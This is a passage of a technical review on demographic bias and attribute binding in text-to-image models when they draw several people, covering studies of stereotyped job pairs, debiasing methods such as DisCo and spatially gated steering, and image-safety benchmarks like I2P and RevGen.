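In both versions of the test, women made up about two thirds of the people pictured alone and almost exactly half of the people in pairs. One explanation is that DALL·E 3 tends to draw a man and a woman when a prompt asks for two people, and usually gives the man the job more associated with men. Another is that the contrast between two jobs strengthens the stereotype of each. The averages fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require knowing how many pictures contained one man and one woman, and what happens when both jobs are associated with men, such as sheriff and carpenter. The test only pairs jobs with opposite stereotypes, so it can't show the second of these.

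The partner's job may matter. When the researchers paired the five most stereotyped jobs from one list with the five from the other, the score was 92. The same jobs averaged about 71 across all their partners. A secretary is apparently more likely to be shown as a woman beside a sheriff than beside someone in a job with a weaker stereotype. But this is a small sample, since five jobs on each side make only 50 ordered pairs.

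These prompts didn't request any genders, so the results don't show the generator putting a requested gender on the wrong person. A test of binding would ask for a female CEO on the left and a male assistant on the right, and count how often the genders came out reversed. It would also need to swap the requested genders, to show whether the errors follow the stereotype, and to generate each person alone, to show whether the errors occur only when two people share a picture. Earlier experiments on colour suggest that unusual combinations would fail more often, but for people this is still a prediction.

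The findings also come from one product, DALL·E 3, released in 2023. Wan and Chang tried Stable Diffusion 2 as well, but it failed to draw most of the pairs. Changes to the prompt easily shifted DALL·E 3's defaults. Adding a sentence saying that anyone can hold either job, regardless of gender, cut the score for the ten most stereotyped jobs from 92 to 26. In the test of rank, the same intervention overshot zero, moving the score from 18.98 to −11.12. When GPT-4 inspected sample pictures and suggested corrections to the prompt, the scores were near zero, at 2.00 for occupation and 5.09 for rank. Defaults that depend this much on wording may well differ in current products. The most similar later studies cover related questions but do not repeat the study.

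### An automatic judge that failed on pairs

Wan and Chang also tried to replace the human annotators with BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022. They asked it, for example, what gender the nurse on the right was. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.90 for pictures of one person but 0.06 for pairs, which is barely better than chance.

FairFace, a classifier that finds each face and labels it separately, scored 0.83 on single people and 0.89 on pairs, so the pictures themselves weren't the problem. BLIP could recognize gender but evidently couldn't connect the question to the right person. If it gave the same answer for both people in a picture of a man and a woman, for instance, it would always be right about exactly one of them, and its agreement would be close to zero.

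A judge that excels on portraits can therefore still be useless on pictures of two people, and a validation study that contains only portraits won't reveal this. Newer vision-language models are much more capable than BLIP, but their weak results on MultiBind suggest that they also need to be tested on pictures of two people.

Separate face labels don't show which character each face belongs to. FairFace can label a face as female, but identifying her as the nurse depends on her position or uniform. If the generator has put the nurse on the wrong side, a judge that relies on position will assign her gender to the sheriff.

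### Two or three people with the same job

Gender seems to be more balanced when a picture shows several people with the same job rather than one person alone. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate the faces of one, two or three people in each of 50 occupations. They measured bias as the average difference in frequency between each pair of groups, which for two genders is the gap between the share of men and the share of women.

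| People requested | Gender bias, all faces | Gender bias, largest face only | Race bias, all faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | not reported | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Two | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

For one person, the race figure also comes from the largest face.

A gap of 0.67 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and a gap of 0.43 means about 72% to 28%. The largest-face figures also fell, and they are the fairer comparison because they always use one face per picture. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-4o also leaned less towards men in groups.

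These findings are compatible with those of the Paired Stereotype Test. A generator that tends to draw one man and one woman in each pair would produce more balanced pictures of two doctors. It would also tend to make one of a sheriff and a secretary a man and the other a woman, so the roles could become more stereotyped even as the overall gender balance improved. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two experiments used different models and neither includes a count of mixed pairs.

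Race bias hardly changed. The researchers used four racial categories, for which the measure can't exceed 0.5, so scores of 0.42 to 0.45 mean that nearly everyone in a given occupation fell into the same category. One category combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, and the measure misses any variety within it. Still, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 may tend to mix genders when people share a picture, it has no similar tendency for race.

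Shen and colleagues then trained the model to produce more balanced results, using prompts about one person, and the improvement carried over to groups. Gender bias over all faces fell to 0.18 for two people and 0.16 for three, and race bias fell to 0.15 and 0.19. Defaults in group pictures therefore seem to depend at least partly on the same associations as defaults in portraits.

These figures pool the faces from many pictures. A gender bias of zero could mean that every picture has one man and one woman, or that half the pictures have two men and half have two women. Finding out whether people in the same picture influence each other requires analyzing each picture separately.

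### Clothes and descriptions that shift gender

How a prompt describes a person can also change the gender the model fills in. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2026) give the example of an assistant whose pink hat makes the model more likely to draw a woman. They generated 200 pictures for each occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with the job alone and then with added clothing or objects. Their measure of gender imbalance is zero for an even split and rises as the pictures lean towards either gender.

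| Job | Job alone | With clothing or an object |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average for all jobs tested | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Li and colleagues stress that such additions can amplify bias. The imbalance grew for assistants and secretaries but shrank considerably for mechanics and nurses, and the average didn't change. Clothing changes defaults in both directions, as one would expect if each item brings its own associations. In the CLIP text encoder, the vector for "pink" is close to the one for women, while that for "orange" is closer to the one for men.

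Adding clothing or an object to the prompt also undid some attempts to remove bias. One existing method, DGDebias, reduced the imbalance for CEOs to 0.04 when the prompt gave only the job, but it was 0.61 when the prompt included these details. Li and colleagues built a method that separates the gender associations from each word's vector and corrects for them during generation. Their method kept the average at 0.04 in both cases.

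Less obvious wording can have a similar effect. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for such wording. A language model wrote prompts that don't mention gender, while classifiers applied to the image generator's internal activity steered the language model towards wording that produces one gender. Describing a scientist as having "intense focus" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. In the version of Stable Diffusion that Shen and colleagues had trained for balance, ordinary prompts about occupations gave 49% men, but the prompts found by the search gave 76%.

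All of these prompts describe one person, so they show only that a person's own hat or expression can affect their default gender. In a group, the same words might also affect other people. Neither study tests this by prompting for an assistant in a pink hat and a manager, with both genders unspecified, and then changing only the hat from pink to orange. If the manager's gender also shifted, the hat's association with gender would have leaked from the assistant to the manager, even though the hat stayed on the right person.

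### Asking for a particular mix of people

Users can also specify who should be in the picture. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues tested in September 2026 how well recent open models, including HiDream-O1-Image, follow such requests. They first asked for portraits of medical workers, specifying one of 16 combinations of gender, age group and race. According to GPT-5.5's labels, 97.4% of HiDream's 1,000 portraits matched the request.

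The researchers then asked for three adults together in a medical setting, specifying the mix of gender, age and race. For example, they might ask for two women and one man, of whom two were young and one was older, and one was white, one Black and one Asian. They used eight such combinations. GPT-5.5 counted the people in the foreground and labelled each one separately, and software added up the totals. Only 21.9% of the pictures matched the request.

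If the three people were independent and each came out right as often as in the portraits, about 92% of the trios would match. Far fewer did, but interference between people is only one possible reason. A busy hospital scene can also contain the wrong number of people, which is unlikely in a portrait. The group prompts ask for a candid moment with natural activity, which makes faces harder to draw and to label. Most importantly, when a prompt gives totals, the generator has to work out a set of people who satisfy all of them, which the portrait prompts don't require.

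The trios matched one of the eight combinations 62.4% of the time, so about 40% of all the pictures showed an acceptable trio other than the one requested. A single mistake can cause this. If the request is for two young adults and one older adult, and the older adult comes out young, the picture shows three young adults, which is another of the eight combinations.

Some of the errors may be labelling errors. When HiDream was asked for portraits of Hispanic people, GPT-5.5 labelled 12.7% of them as Asian. The figure was 22.4% for Qwen-Image and 46.9% for Flux. Jiang and colleagues treat the labels as perceptions, not true identities. Half the trio prompts include a Hispanic adult, so confusion at HiDream's portrait rate would account for about six of the 78 percentage points between the result and a perfect score. The confusion could be more common in group scenes, where faces are smaller,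 but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

The experiment can't detect misbinding because it checks totals, not which person has which attribute. One prompt asks for one man and two women, one older adult and two young ones, and one white, one Black and one Asian person. The man could be white, Black or Asian, and so could the older adult, so nine different trios would pass. If the model began generating an older Asian woman but produced an older Black man instead, the totals could still be correct. A prompt that described each person individually would test binding, and the generator wouldn't have to work out a valid combination. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would show how much of the failure comes from working out the combination.

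Results were even worse when a single prompt listed the eight acceptable combinations and told HiDream to pick one at random. Only 2.8% of the trios matched any of the eight. Even with explicit requests, Qwen-Image produced one of the eight combinations just once in 1,000 pictures.

The paper's remedy is to generate many pictures and select from them. For trios, getting very close to the desired distribution required generating about 12 pictures for every one kept. This helps someone assembling a balanced collection, but it doesn't make any individual picture more likely to follow its prompt.

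### Why larger audits say little about groups

Large studies of bias often exclude the pictures that would provide better evidence of how image generators mix up people's attributes. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. They kept 2,293,295 of the roughly 3.2 million pictures, removing those that showed no people, people of unclear gender or people of different genders together.

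Girrbach and colleagues excluded pictures showing both men and women. This makes sense for their purpose, because they wanted to calculate the share of male and female pictures for every prompt. They found women mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. But the restriction rules out a picture of a man repairing a sink while a woman holds the baby, which shows the division of roles more directly than two separate portraits would. They did keep groups of men and groups of women, and they labelled people individually before deciding which pictures to keep, so the same labels could in principle support a study of mixed groups.

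Other audits look at several attributes at once but still treat each picture as one person. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, compare a set of generated pictures with a reference set that has the desired mix of people. Their measure is:

MPR = max over c in C of | average of c over the generated set − average of c over the reference set |

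Each c is a function that assigns a number to a picture based on the gender, age and race of the person in it, and C is the set of functions the researchers choose to check. The measure is the largest gap for any function in C.

The measure can find imbalances that separate checks miss. Suppose a set of portraits is half old men and half young women. Gender and age are each balanced when checked alone, but the set has no young men or old women. A function that gives +1 to old men and young women and −1 to everyone else averages 1 on this set and 0 on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations, so the measured gap is 1.

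A method that balances one attribute can leave the others, and their combinations, largely unchanged. For a set of occupations, FairDiffusion reduced the gap for gender from 1.18 to 0.27, on a scale that runs to 2. When Jung and colleagues checked gender, age and race together, the gap fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

Their prompts ask for a portrait of one person, and each picture gets one set of labels, but the formula would also allow labels for more than one person. If each picture's labels described both a doctor and a nurse, one of the functions could check how often the doctor is an older man and the nurse a young woman. This would extend the Paired Stereotype Test to several attributes, though the labels would have to be accurate for each person.

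Even MultiHuman-Testbench, which was designed for groups, used portraits for its demographic comparisons.

### Age and body shape

Several of these studies cover age, but nearly always as a property of a whole picture or as a total. Jiang and colleagues counted young and older adults. Shen and colleagues adjusted the share of older people in portraits, and also found that changing some defaults can shift others. When they balanced gender and race without controlling age, the share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. The tests with reference photographs, such as MultiBind, did not score age or build separately.

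Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied generated pictures of people, using prompts that varied height, weight and build with words such as "tall", "slim" and "stout". But they measured bias only in gender, race and age, and recorded one value of each per picture, even though some prompts asked for two people. They acknowledge that their test of whether pictures follow the prompt covers only one concept at a time. Their list of ages runs from baby to old but omits young adults, the group that generators probably draw most.

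Errors in the automatic labels account for part of the difficulty. In their check, a vision-language model identified gender correctly 93.8% of the time and race 92.3%, but age only 84.5%. If those rates held for each person in a group and the errors were independent, the model would get all four genders right in 77% of four-person pictures and all four ages right in 51%, so even a flawless generator would appear to get someone's age wrong about half the time. The BLIP result suggests that accuracy on groups could be even lower.

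Body shape is harder still. A picture of the tall woman in the red coat alone may not show how tall she is. Her height becomes visible when the short young man stands next to her, but only as a comparison between the two. Build is easier to see in a solo picture, though a coat or the way someone is sitting can hide it.

A direct test would have to control who is standing next to whom. For age, researchers could describe a woman of 30 and generate her beside a man of 70, beside a man of 25 and alone, with her face at the same size each time. People would then estimate her age from a picture cropped to show only her, because a person of 50 looks younger next to someone of 80. The influence of her companion would be:

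L = (her average apparent age beside the older man) − (her average apparent age beside the younger man)

If she looks 36 beside the older man and 31 beside the younger man, L is five years. The pictures of her alone would show whether the older man makes her look older, the younger man makes her look younger, or both.

The researchers would also need to run the test without stating her age. People photographed together are often close in age, so a generator that makes her older to match her companion may be making a reasonable choice when the prompt doesn't give her age, but it is making an error when the prompt says she is 30. Comparing the two versions would distinguish leakage from a shifting default, which the Paired Stereotype Test couldn't do for gender.

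The same design could test build by using a slim and a heavy companion, with everyone in similar fitted clothes and the same pose. Judges could match each person to a graded series of body outlines, which would catch partial changes that labels such as "slim" would miss. The three-dimensional reconstructions that Lin and colleagues used to check contact between bodies might help, if they estimate build accurately in generated pictures. To test height, the scene would need an object of known size, such as a doorway, so that judges could measure each person without comparing the two people.

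Such a test would need hundreds of pictures. If a generator gave a person the wrong build in 5% of solo pictures and 10% of group pictures, detecting the difference reliably would take about 430 pictures of each kind, and more if the judges made mistakes.

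## Methods that keep people's attributes apart

A method that reduces these errors can also help explain them. If blocking attention between the woman in the red coat and the man in the blue suit stops his suit from turning red, attention was probably carrying the colour. This evidence is weaker when a method changes several things at once, as most do, or when it trains a model towards better results without targeting a specific cause.

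A generator can draw three different faces without giving each person the attributes in the prompt, so a test that measures only variety doesn't show whether the attributes are correct.

### Confining attention to regions

Bounded Attention, which Dahary and colleagues tested mainly on images of animals, requires the user to supply a box for each subject. It then masks unwanted connections by setting their attention scores to minus infinity. In the example prompt, a position in the man's box could then draw on his description, the rest of his box and the background, but not on the woman or her description.

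In the early steps, the method also moves the unfinished picture towards the requested layout. It calculates a loss for each subject, which is high when attention to that subject falls outside its box, and adjusts the picture to reduce the losses. Once the layout has formed, it stops adjusting the picture and uses only the mask.

An older method, Layout Guidance, makes similar adjustments but has no mask, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of placing subjects from that of isolating them. Layout Guidance gave a hamster and a squirrel different colours, but their fur looked cartoonish, and in another picture a puppy lost its face. In its picture of a crab and a frog, both animals had a frog's eyes and a crab's legs. Putting subjects in separate places evidently doesn't stop them from exchanging features. Forcing a layout can also cause problems, and *The Attention Triangle in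 Audio-Video Models* (2026) lists conflict between an imposed layout and the starting noise among the proposed causes of leakage.

Dahary and colleagues argue that the mask must cover both attention to the text and attention within the picture, because leakage through one reinforces leakage through the other. *MIFO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its attention maps, where related words and separate parts of the picture draw on each other. The method therefore applies boxes to both kinds of attention. The maps alone don't show how much each kind contributes to mistakes in the finished picture.

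*MultiCompose* (2026) also isolates subjects, in SDXL. In its maps, attention to "dog" stays on the dog and attention to "guitar" stays on the guitar, while an older method spreads both more widely. But MultiCompose also changes how the model learns the vector for each subject, so the more focused attention can't be attributed to the isolation alone.

Boxes are inconvenient for users, and they suit people standing apart better than people hugging, who don't fit into separate boxes.

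### Isolating reference photographs

In the MultiHuman-Testbench paper, Borse and colleagues present a version of isolation that doesn't need boxes from the user. They applied it to OmniGen, which processes the prompt, the reference photographs and the unfinished picture as one sequence of tokens.

Partway through generation, one method outlines each person in the unfinished picture. It then measures how strongly attention connects each outlined region to each input photograph, and pairs photographs with regions to make the connections strongest overall. From then on, a mask stops each photograph's tokens from using information from any part of the picture except its paired region.

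The published formula applies this restriction in only one direction. It stops the woman's photograph from taking information from the man's region, but still lets the man's region take information from her photograph, which is the more obvious way for her face to appear on him. The method therefore tests only part of the attention explanation.

The researchers also improved IR-Diffusion, the method from *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention*. IR-Diffusion already isolated its subjects, so the gain probably comes mainly from better pairing of faces with regions. In a separate test, they gave several systems a picture of the poses people should take. The table shows each system's scores before and after the change.

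| System | Change | Right number of people | Facial similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen | Regional isolation | 60.5% → 60.3% | 49.4 → 54.5 |
| IR-Diffusion | Better pairing | 62.4% → 62.6% | 27.6 → 33.3 |
| OmniGen | Poses supplied | 60.5% → 77.2% | 49.4 → 48.2 |
| UniPortrait | Poses supplied | 58.5% → 78.3% | 44.2 → 49.2 |
| RectifID | Poses supplied | 37.8% → 90.1% | 18.6 → 26.4 |
| MIP-Adapter | Poses supplied | 39.2% → 81.5% | 11.9 → 14.1 |

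Isolation improved likeness without changing the count, while poses greatly improved the count and had less effect on likeness. Likeness also rose with poses for UniPortrait and RectifID, but perhaps only because fewer people were missing, since each missing person scores zero. These results suggest that leaving people out and getting their faces wrong have partly separate causes.

The researchers chose the poses by hand and took some from earlier pictures that already had the right number of people, which made the poses unusually helpful. With isolation, a higher likeness score could mean less mixing or just better faces. The researchers saw fewer blended faces in OmniGen's pictures, but they didn't count them. Subtracting the resemblance between the real people, as MultiBind does, would show how much of the five-point gain came from less mixing.

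### Guiding layout first and attributes second

CoBind, the method from Chen and colleagues, checks where attention is going. When an attribute seems to be attaching to the wrong subject, it adjusts the unfinished picture rather than blocking attention.

The method first parses the prompt into subjects, attributes and relations to record explicitly that "red" belongs to "coat". During roughly the first 30% of the steps, it adjusts the picture so that every subject has a region and the regions are in the right places. Between 30% and 70%, it mainly adjusts attributes. The generator then finishes the details without further adjustment.

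For each attribute a and subject e, CoBind calculates a score s(a, e), the share of the attribute's attention that falls in the subject's region. The loss for an attribute that belongs to subject e is:

L = −log [ exp(s(a, e) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, eₖ) / τ) ]

The sum covers all the subjects, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in their shares of attention. If τ is 0.1, and 60% of the attention to "red" falls on the coat and 30% on the suit, the loss is about 0.05. If each gets 45%, the loss rises to 0.69, and CoBind adjusts the picture to reduce it. Giving the coat more attention lowers the loss only if the coat ends up with a larger share than the suit.

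The draft reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores an average of 0.453 with CoBind and 0.325 without it on a test of prompts about objects. CoBind also increases generation time from 3.7 to 8.1 seconds. But the results section is unfinished and still contains instructions about what to write there, so these figures may be placeholders and aren't reliable evidence that the method works.

Even a finished version might struggle with groups of people, because they are all subjects of the same kind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with two subjects of the same kind, such as a red dog and a blue dog, because their regions may merge early on.

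### Training a model to draw different people

DisCo, which Borse and colleagues developed alongside DiverseHumans, uses reinforcement learning to make a generator draw people who look different from each other. For each training prompt, the generator makes a group of 21 pictures, and software gives each picture a reward r. Its advantage over the rest of the group is:

Advantage = (r − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers trained on 30,000 prompts that GPT-5 wrote about groups of two to seven people, and used no photographs.

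The total reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

- **Variety within the picture:** 1 minus the similarity of the two most similar faces. A picture with fewer than two faces gets 0.5.
- **Variety across pictures:** The software measures the average similarity of all the faces in the group of pictures, then measures it again without this picture's faces. The picture gets a higher reward if the remaining faces are more alike without it.
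- **Count:** 1 for exactly the requested number of people, and 0 otherwise.
- **Quality:** a score from HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer and how well they fit the prompt.

On DiverseHumans, training raised Flux-Dev's Unique Face Accuracy from 48.2% to 98.6% and its Global Identity Spread from 50.5% to 98.3%. On MultiHuman-Testbench, Unique Face Accuracy also rose, from 56.5% to 94.3%, so the improvement isn't limited to prompts like those in training.

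The same face-recognition model supplied the training reward and the test score, so Flux could in principle have learned to make faces that the software can tell apart but people can't. The small study in which people compared pictures makes this unlikely to explain the whole gain. The researchers also tried ordinary training on the best picture from each group, which reached only 73.0% and took 33 hours, compared with 13 for DisCo.

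To see what each reward contributes, the researchers added the rewards one at a time to Krea-Dev, a version of Flux specialized for a particular visual style.

| Training | Count accuracy | Unique Face Accuracy | Global Identity Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
| Variety within each picture | 66.2% | 78.6% | 50.8% |
| Also variety across pictures | 67.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
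| Also count | 81.1% | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| Also quality | 79.2% | 82.6% | 73.7% |
| Also easier prompts first | 83.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

When the researchers rewarded only variety within each picture, far fewer pictures contained a repeated face, but Global Identity Spread hardly changed because the same faces now recurred across different pictures. The model also learned to draw fewer people. The reward encourages this, because a lone face gets 0.5 while two nearly identical faces get almost nothing, and each extra person is another chance for a close match. Missing people also lower Global Identity Spread, which may partly explain why it didn't rise.

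The quality reward was also corrective. Without it, the model sometimes arranged faces in a grid, which satisfied the other rewards but didn't look like a real scene.

Duplicates don't always move elsewhere to the same extent. In a shorter run with Flux-Dev, the researchers dropped the reward for variety across pictures but kept the other three. Global Identity Spread still rose from the original 50.5% to 80.1%.

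DisCo does not block any attention, and it is unclear from its success what training corrected. The model may have stopped copying features between people, or it may have stopped using the same few default faces.

### Adjusting each person separately

Applying a correction for stereotypes to a whole group scene can give the overall collection of pictures a better mix of people while making the people within each picture more alike.

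*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) compares a bias correction applied to the whole scene with one that treats each person separately. The whole-scene method, Embedding Arithmetic, comes from the same researchers' earlier work. It encodes pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse" and the same prompt with a gender or race added, and averages the differences between their vectors. Adding this average to a new prompt's vector shifts everyone in the picture towards that group.

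Their new method, Spatially Gated Steering, uses the same vectors but applies them person by person. With FLUX.1-Dev and 21 steps, it works as follows:

1. The generator runs normally for four steps.
2. A small additional network reads the generator's attention maps and outlines each person in the unfinished picture.
3. The software assigns each person at random to one of eight combinations of two genders and four racial categories.
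4. For the next six steps, the generator makes one prediction from the original prompt and one more for each person, with the prompt's vector shifted towards that person's assigned group. The software applies each person's changes only inside their outline.
5. The remaining steps run normally.

The fourth stage uses this formula:

v = v_base + λ Σᵢ (vᵢ − v_base) ⊙ Mᵢ

Each v is a prediction of how the picture should change at that step. v_base comes from the original prompt and vᵢ from the shifted prompt for person i. Mᵢ is 1 inside that person's outline and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ is position-by-position multiplication, and λ sets the strength. The appearance of the nurse on the left can therefore shift towards one group and that of the nurse on the right towards another.

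The researchers measured variety within each picture with an entropy score:

H = −(1 / log min(n, 8)) Σ p_g log p_g

Here n is the number of faces and p_g is the share of them in group g, one of eight groups. The score is 0 if everyone is in the same group and 1 if everyone is in a different group. A picture of three people with two in the same group scores 0.58.

The second measure, the deviation ratio, describes the collection as a whole. The software pools all the faces from all the pictures and calculates:

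DR = max over c of |share of c − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

C is the number of categories, which is four for race and two for gender. A score of 0 means the faces are split equally among the categories, and 1 means they all fall into one category.

The comparison used 4,500 pictures per method from each of two models. The prompts described two, three or four people in the same job, without specifying gender or race.

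| Model and method | Variety within pictures | Racial imbalance | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, no correction | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| FLUX, whole-scene correction | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| FLUX, per-person steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |
| SD3.5, no correction | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 |
| SD3.5, whole-scene correction | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 |
| SD3.5, per-person steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 |

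An imbalance of 0.748 means that about 81% of the faces from uncorrected FLUX fell into one racial category. The whole-scene correction made the shares of the four categories nearly equal, but it also cut variety within pictures from 0.524 to 0.285. It made FLUX's pictures fit their prompts less well too. The loss of variety doesn't depend on damaging the picture, because on SD3.5 variety fell by a similar amount with almost no change in prompt fit.

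Per-person steering greatly increased variety on both models. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that some increase was inevitable, because the method assigns groups at random and the score is higher for mixed groups. Perfect random assignment would average about 0.85 for these group sizes, so the method comes fairly close to the most it could achieve. When people compared pairs of pictures, they judged the steered picture more diverse than the ordinary FLUX picture 88.5% of the time. There was no clear difference in how well the pictures matched their captions.

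Its overall racial balance is harder to interpret. A score of 0.299 could mean that one category makes up 47% of the faces, or that another makes up less than 3%. The second seems more likely, because 25 of the 30 jobs tested scored between 0.27 and 0.333, and a missing category produces a score of exactly one third unless another is heavily overrepresented. The method may therefore be mixing three racial categories well and rarely producing the fourth.

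On FLUX, the whole-scene correction also produced a better gender balance than per-person steering, although the order was reversed on SD3.5.

The comparison included a second whole-scene method, *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which edits the prompt's vectors to remove the directions that distinguish demographic groups. It barely changed racial imbalance on FLUX (0.744), though it did more on SD3.5 (0.385). The version tested altered only the summary vector for the whole prompt. The original also alters the vectors for individual tokens, so it may well do better.

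### What per-person steering costs

Each person requires six additional runs of the network. On FLUX, generating a picture took 7.8 seconds without steering. With steering, it took 12.3 seconds for two people, 14.6 for three and 16.8 for four, which is 1.6 to 2.2 times as long.

The method also becomes less accurate as the group grows. The researchers checked how often each person ended up in the racial category the software had assigned them. They then repeated the test with outlines taken from finished, unsteered versions of the same pictures, where people are easier to outline accurately.

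| People | Correct race, outlines from unfinished picture | Correct race, outlines from finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.3% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 64.3% | 70.1% |

Better outlines eliminated nearly all of the drop between three people and four, so poor outlines probably caused it. Better outlines did not change the drop between two people and three. That drop could come from interference or from smaller faces, which leave less room for the correction to take effect.

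A further experiment suggests when the model settles a person's appearance. In images of two or three people, six steps of steering produced the assigned race 71.3% of the time when steering began after two steps, 70.8% when it began after four, and only 54.5% when it began after six. The researchers attribute the poor result of late steering to too few steps remaining. But steering lasted six steps in each case, so the starting point itself must matter. When steering began after two steps, however, the outlines were less reliable and the background changed more.

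### Stated attributes and variety

Only some of these methods have faced a test of whether each subject gets the attributes in the prompt.

| Method | What the tests measured | Attributes stated for each subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Attention | Features of animals and objects in example pictures | Yes, but mostly for animals |
| Regional isolation | Likeness to reference faces, number of people, actions | No, apart from some actions |
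| CoBind | Colours, shapes, textures and positions of objects | Yes, but only for objects and with draft figures |
| DisCo | Different faces, number of people, general prompt-following | For people, only in example pictures |
| Spatially Gated Steering | Variety and balance of race and gender | No |

Training Flux-Dev with DisCo to draw different faces evidently didn't make it any better at giving objects their requested attributes. Its attribute score on GenEval 2 was 67.2 before training and 66.9 afterwards, even though its score for verbs rose from 19.0 to 27.2. Borse and colleagues show pictures in which each person has the requested clothes and hairstyle, but they don't report how often this happens.

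Training on faces also made people's clothes and body types more varied. The average similarity of clothes within a picture fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and the measure of how many people shared a body type fell from 0.55 to 0.49. This is an improvement for an ordinary crowd, but it could be a mistake for a football team in matching kit or a pair of twins. The tests don't show whether the trained model makes that mistake.

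Spatially Gated Steering has this problem more obviously, because it ignores explicit requests. Given a prompt for four male doctors, it still assigns genders at random and may make some of them women. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest adding a parser that turns steering off when the prompt specifies attributes such as gender.

The software also lets users replace the random assignments with their own, so researchers could use it to test binding. They could prompt for a Black woman on the left and an Asian man on the right, assign those attributes to the matching outlines, and count how often the two people swap gender or race with and without steering. If the errors disappeared only when each person had a separate correction, that would be good evidence that the shared prompt had been mixing the two descriptions.

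## What safety tests of image generators contain

Many bias audits use only portraits, but one published safety test includes scenes with several characters. Another has a set of prompts that all ask for "a person". Most of the remaining test material isn't labeled with the number of people, so the published tests don't show that developers tried their filters mostly on pictures of one person. If they had, the published accuracy figures would be a poor guide to how the filters perform on family photographs or street scenes.

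If a test contains no group scenes, its results don't apply to groups. If it contains group scenes but pools their results with those for portraits, anyone who has the data can still separate the two. If the documentation doesn't give the number of people in each picture, the only way to find out is to look at the pictures.

### Six tests from 2022 to 2026

Some safety tests are lists of prompts, which researchers use to measure how often a generator produces harmful pictures. Others are collections of labelled pictures, which researchers use to measure how often a filter classifies them correctly.

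*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, a list whose name is short for "inappropriate image prompts". It remains in use, and *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) reports results for each of its seven categories. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested filters by comparing eight classifiers on a collection of real and generated pictures. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built both a list of prompts and a collection of pictures, and used the pictures to train a filter called ImageGuard.

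Three newer tests are meant to fill gaps in the older ones. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a written explanation of what makes each prompt's pictures risky. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, introduces RevGen, a test built from descriptions of real images. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers diagrams, forged records and fake screens, which can be harmful even if they show nothing shocking.

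| Test | Size | Source of material | Risks covered | What receives a label | Main results broken down by | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (2022) | 4,703 prompts | Users' prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI images | 7 categories | Each prompt | Category | Not among the labels |
| UnsafeBench (2024) | 10,146 images | Web images and Lexica | 11 categories | Each image | Category; real or generated | Not among the labels |
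| T2ISafety (2025) | 2,669 test prompts; about 68,000 images | Public collections, web images and generated images | 44 categories of toxicity, privacy and fairness | Each image | Type of risk | One person in all 236 fairness prompts; otherwise not among the labels |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt (2025) | 6,432 prompts | Earlier tests and prompts written by GPT-4o | 14 categories | Each prompt, with a written reason | Category | Not among the labels |
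| RevGen (2026) | 10,000 prompts | Descriptions of real images by a vision-language model | Pornography, gore and five restricted characters | Each prompt and each generated image | Type of risk; character | Some scenes with several characters, not reported separately |
| FVH-Bench (2026) | 669 prompts | Prompts written by GPT-5.4 and approved by human reviewers | 10 areas of harm | Each prompt | Generator; filter | Not among the labels |

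None of the breakdowns in the table is by number of people.

### Group scenes without separate results

RevGen is the clearest case of a test that contains group scenes but doesn't report on them. Wang and colleagues had a vision-language model look at pictures from the internet and write prompts that would reproduce them. They then had a language model insert the names of restricted characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob, into some of the harmless prompts. Some of the resulting prompts describe scenes with one character, and others describe scenes with several.

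Wang and colleagues report how often five generators drew each restricted character when asked. For Elsa, the rate ranged from 21.6% to 67.4%. They don't give separate rates for Elsa alone and Elsa beside Snow White, so the test can't show whether adding a second character makes the first harder to draw or detect.

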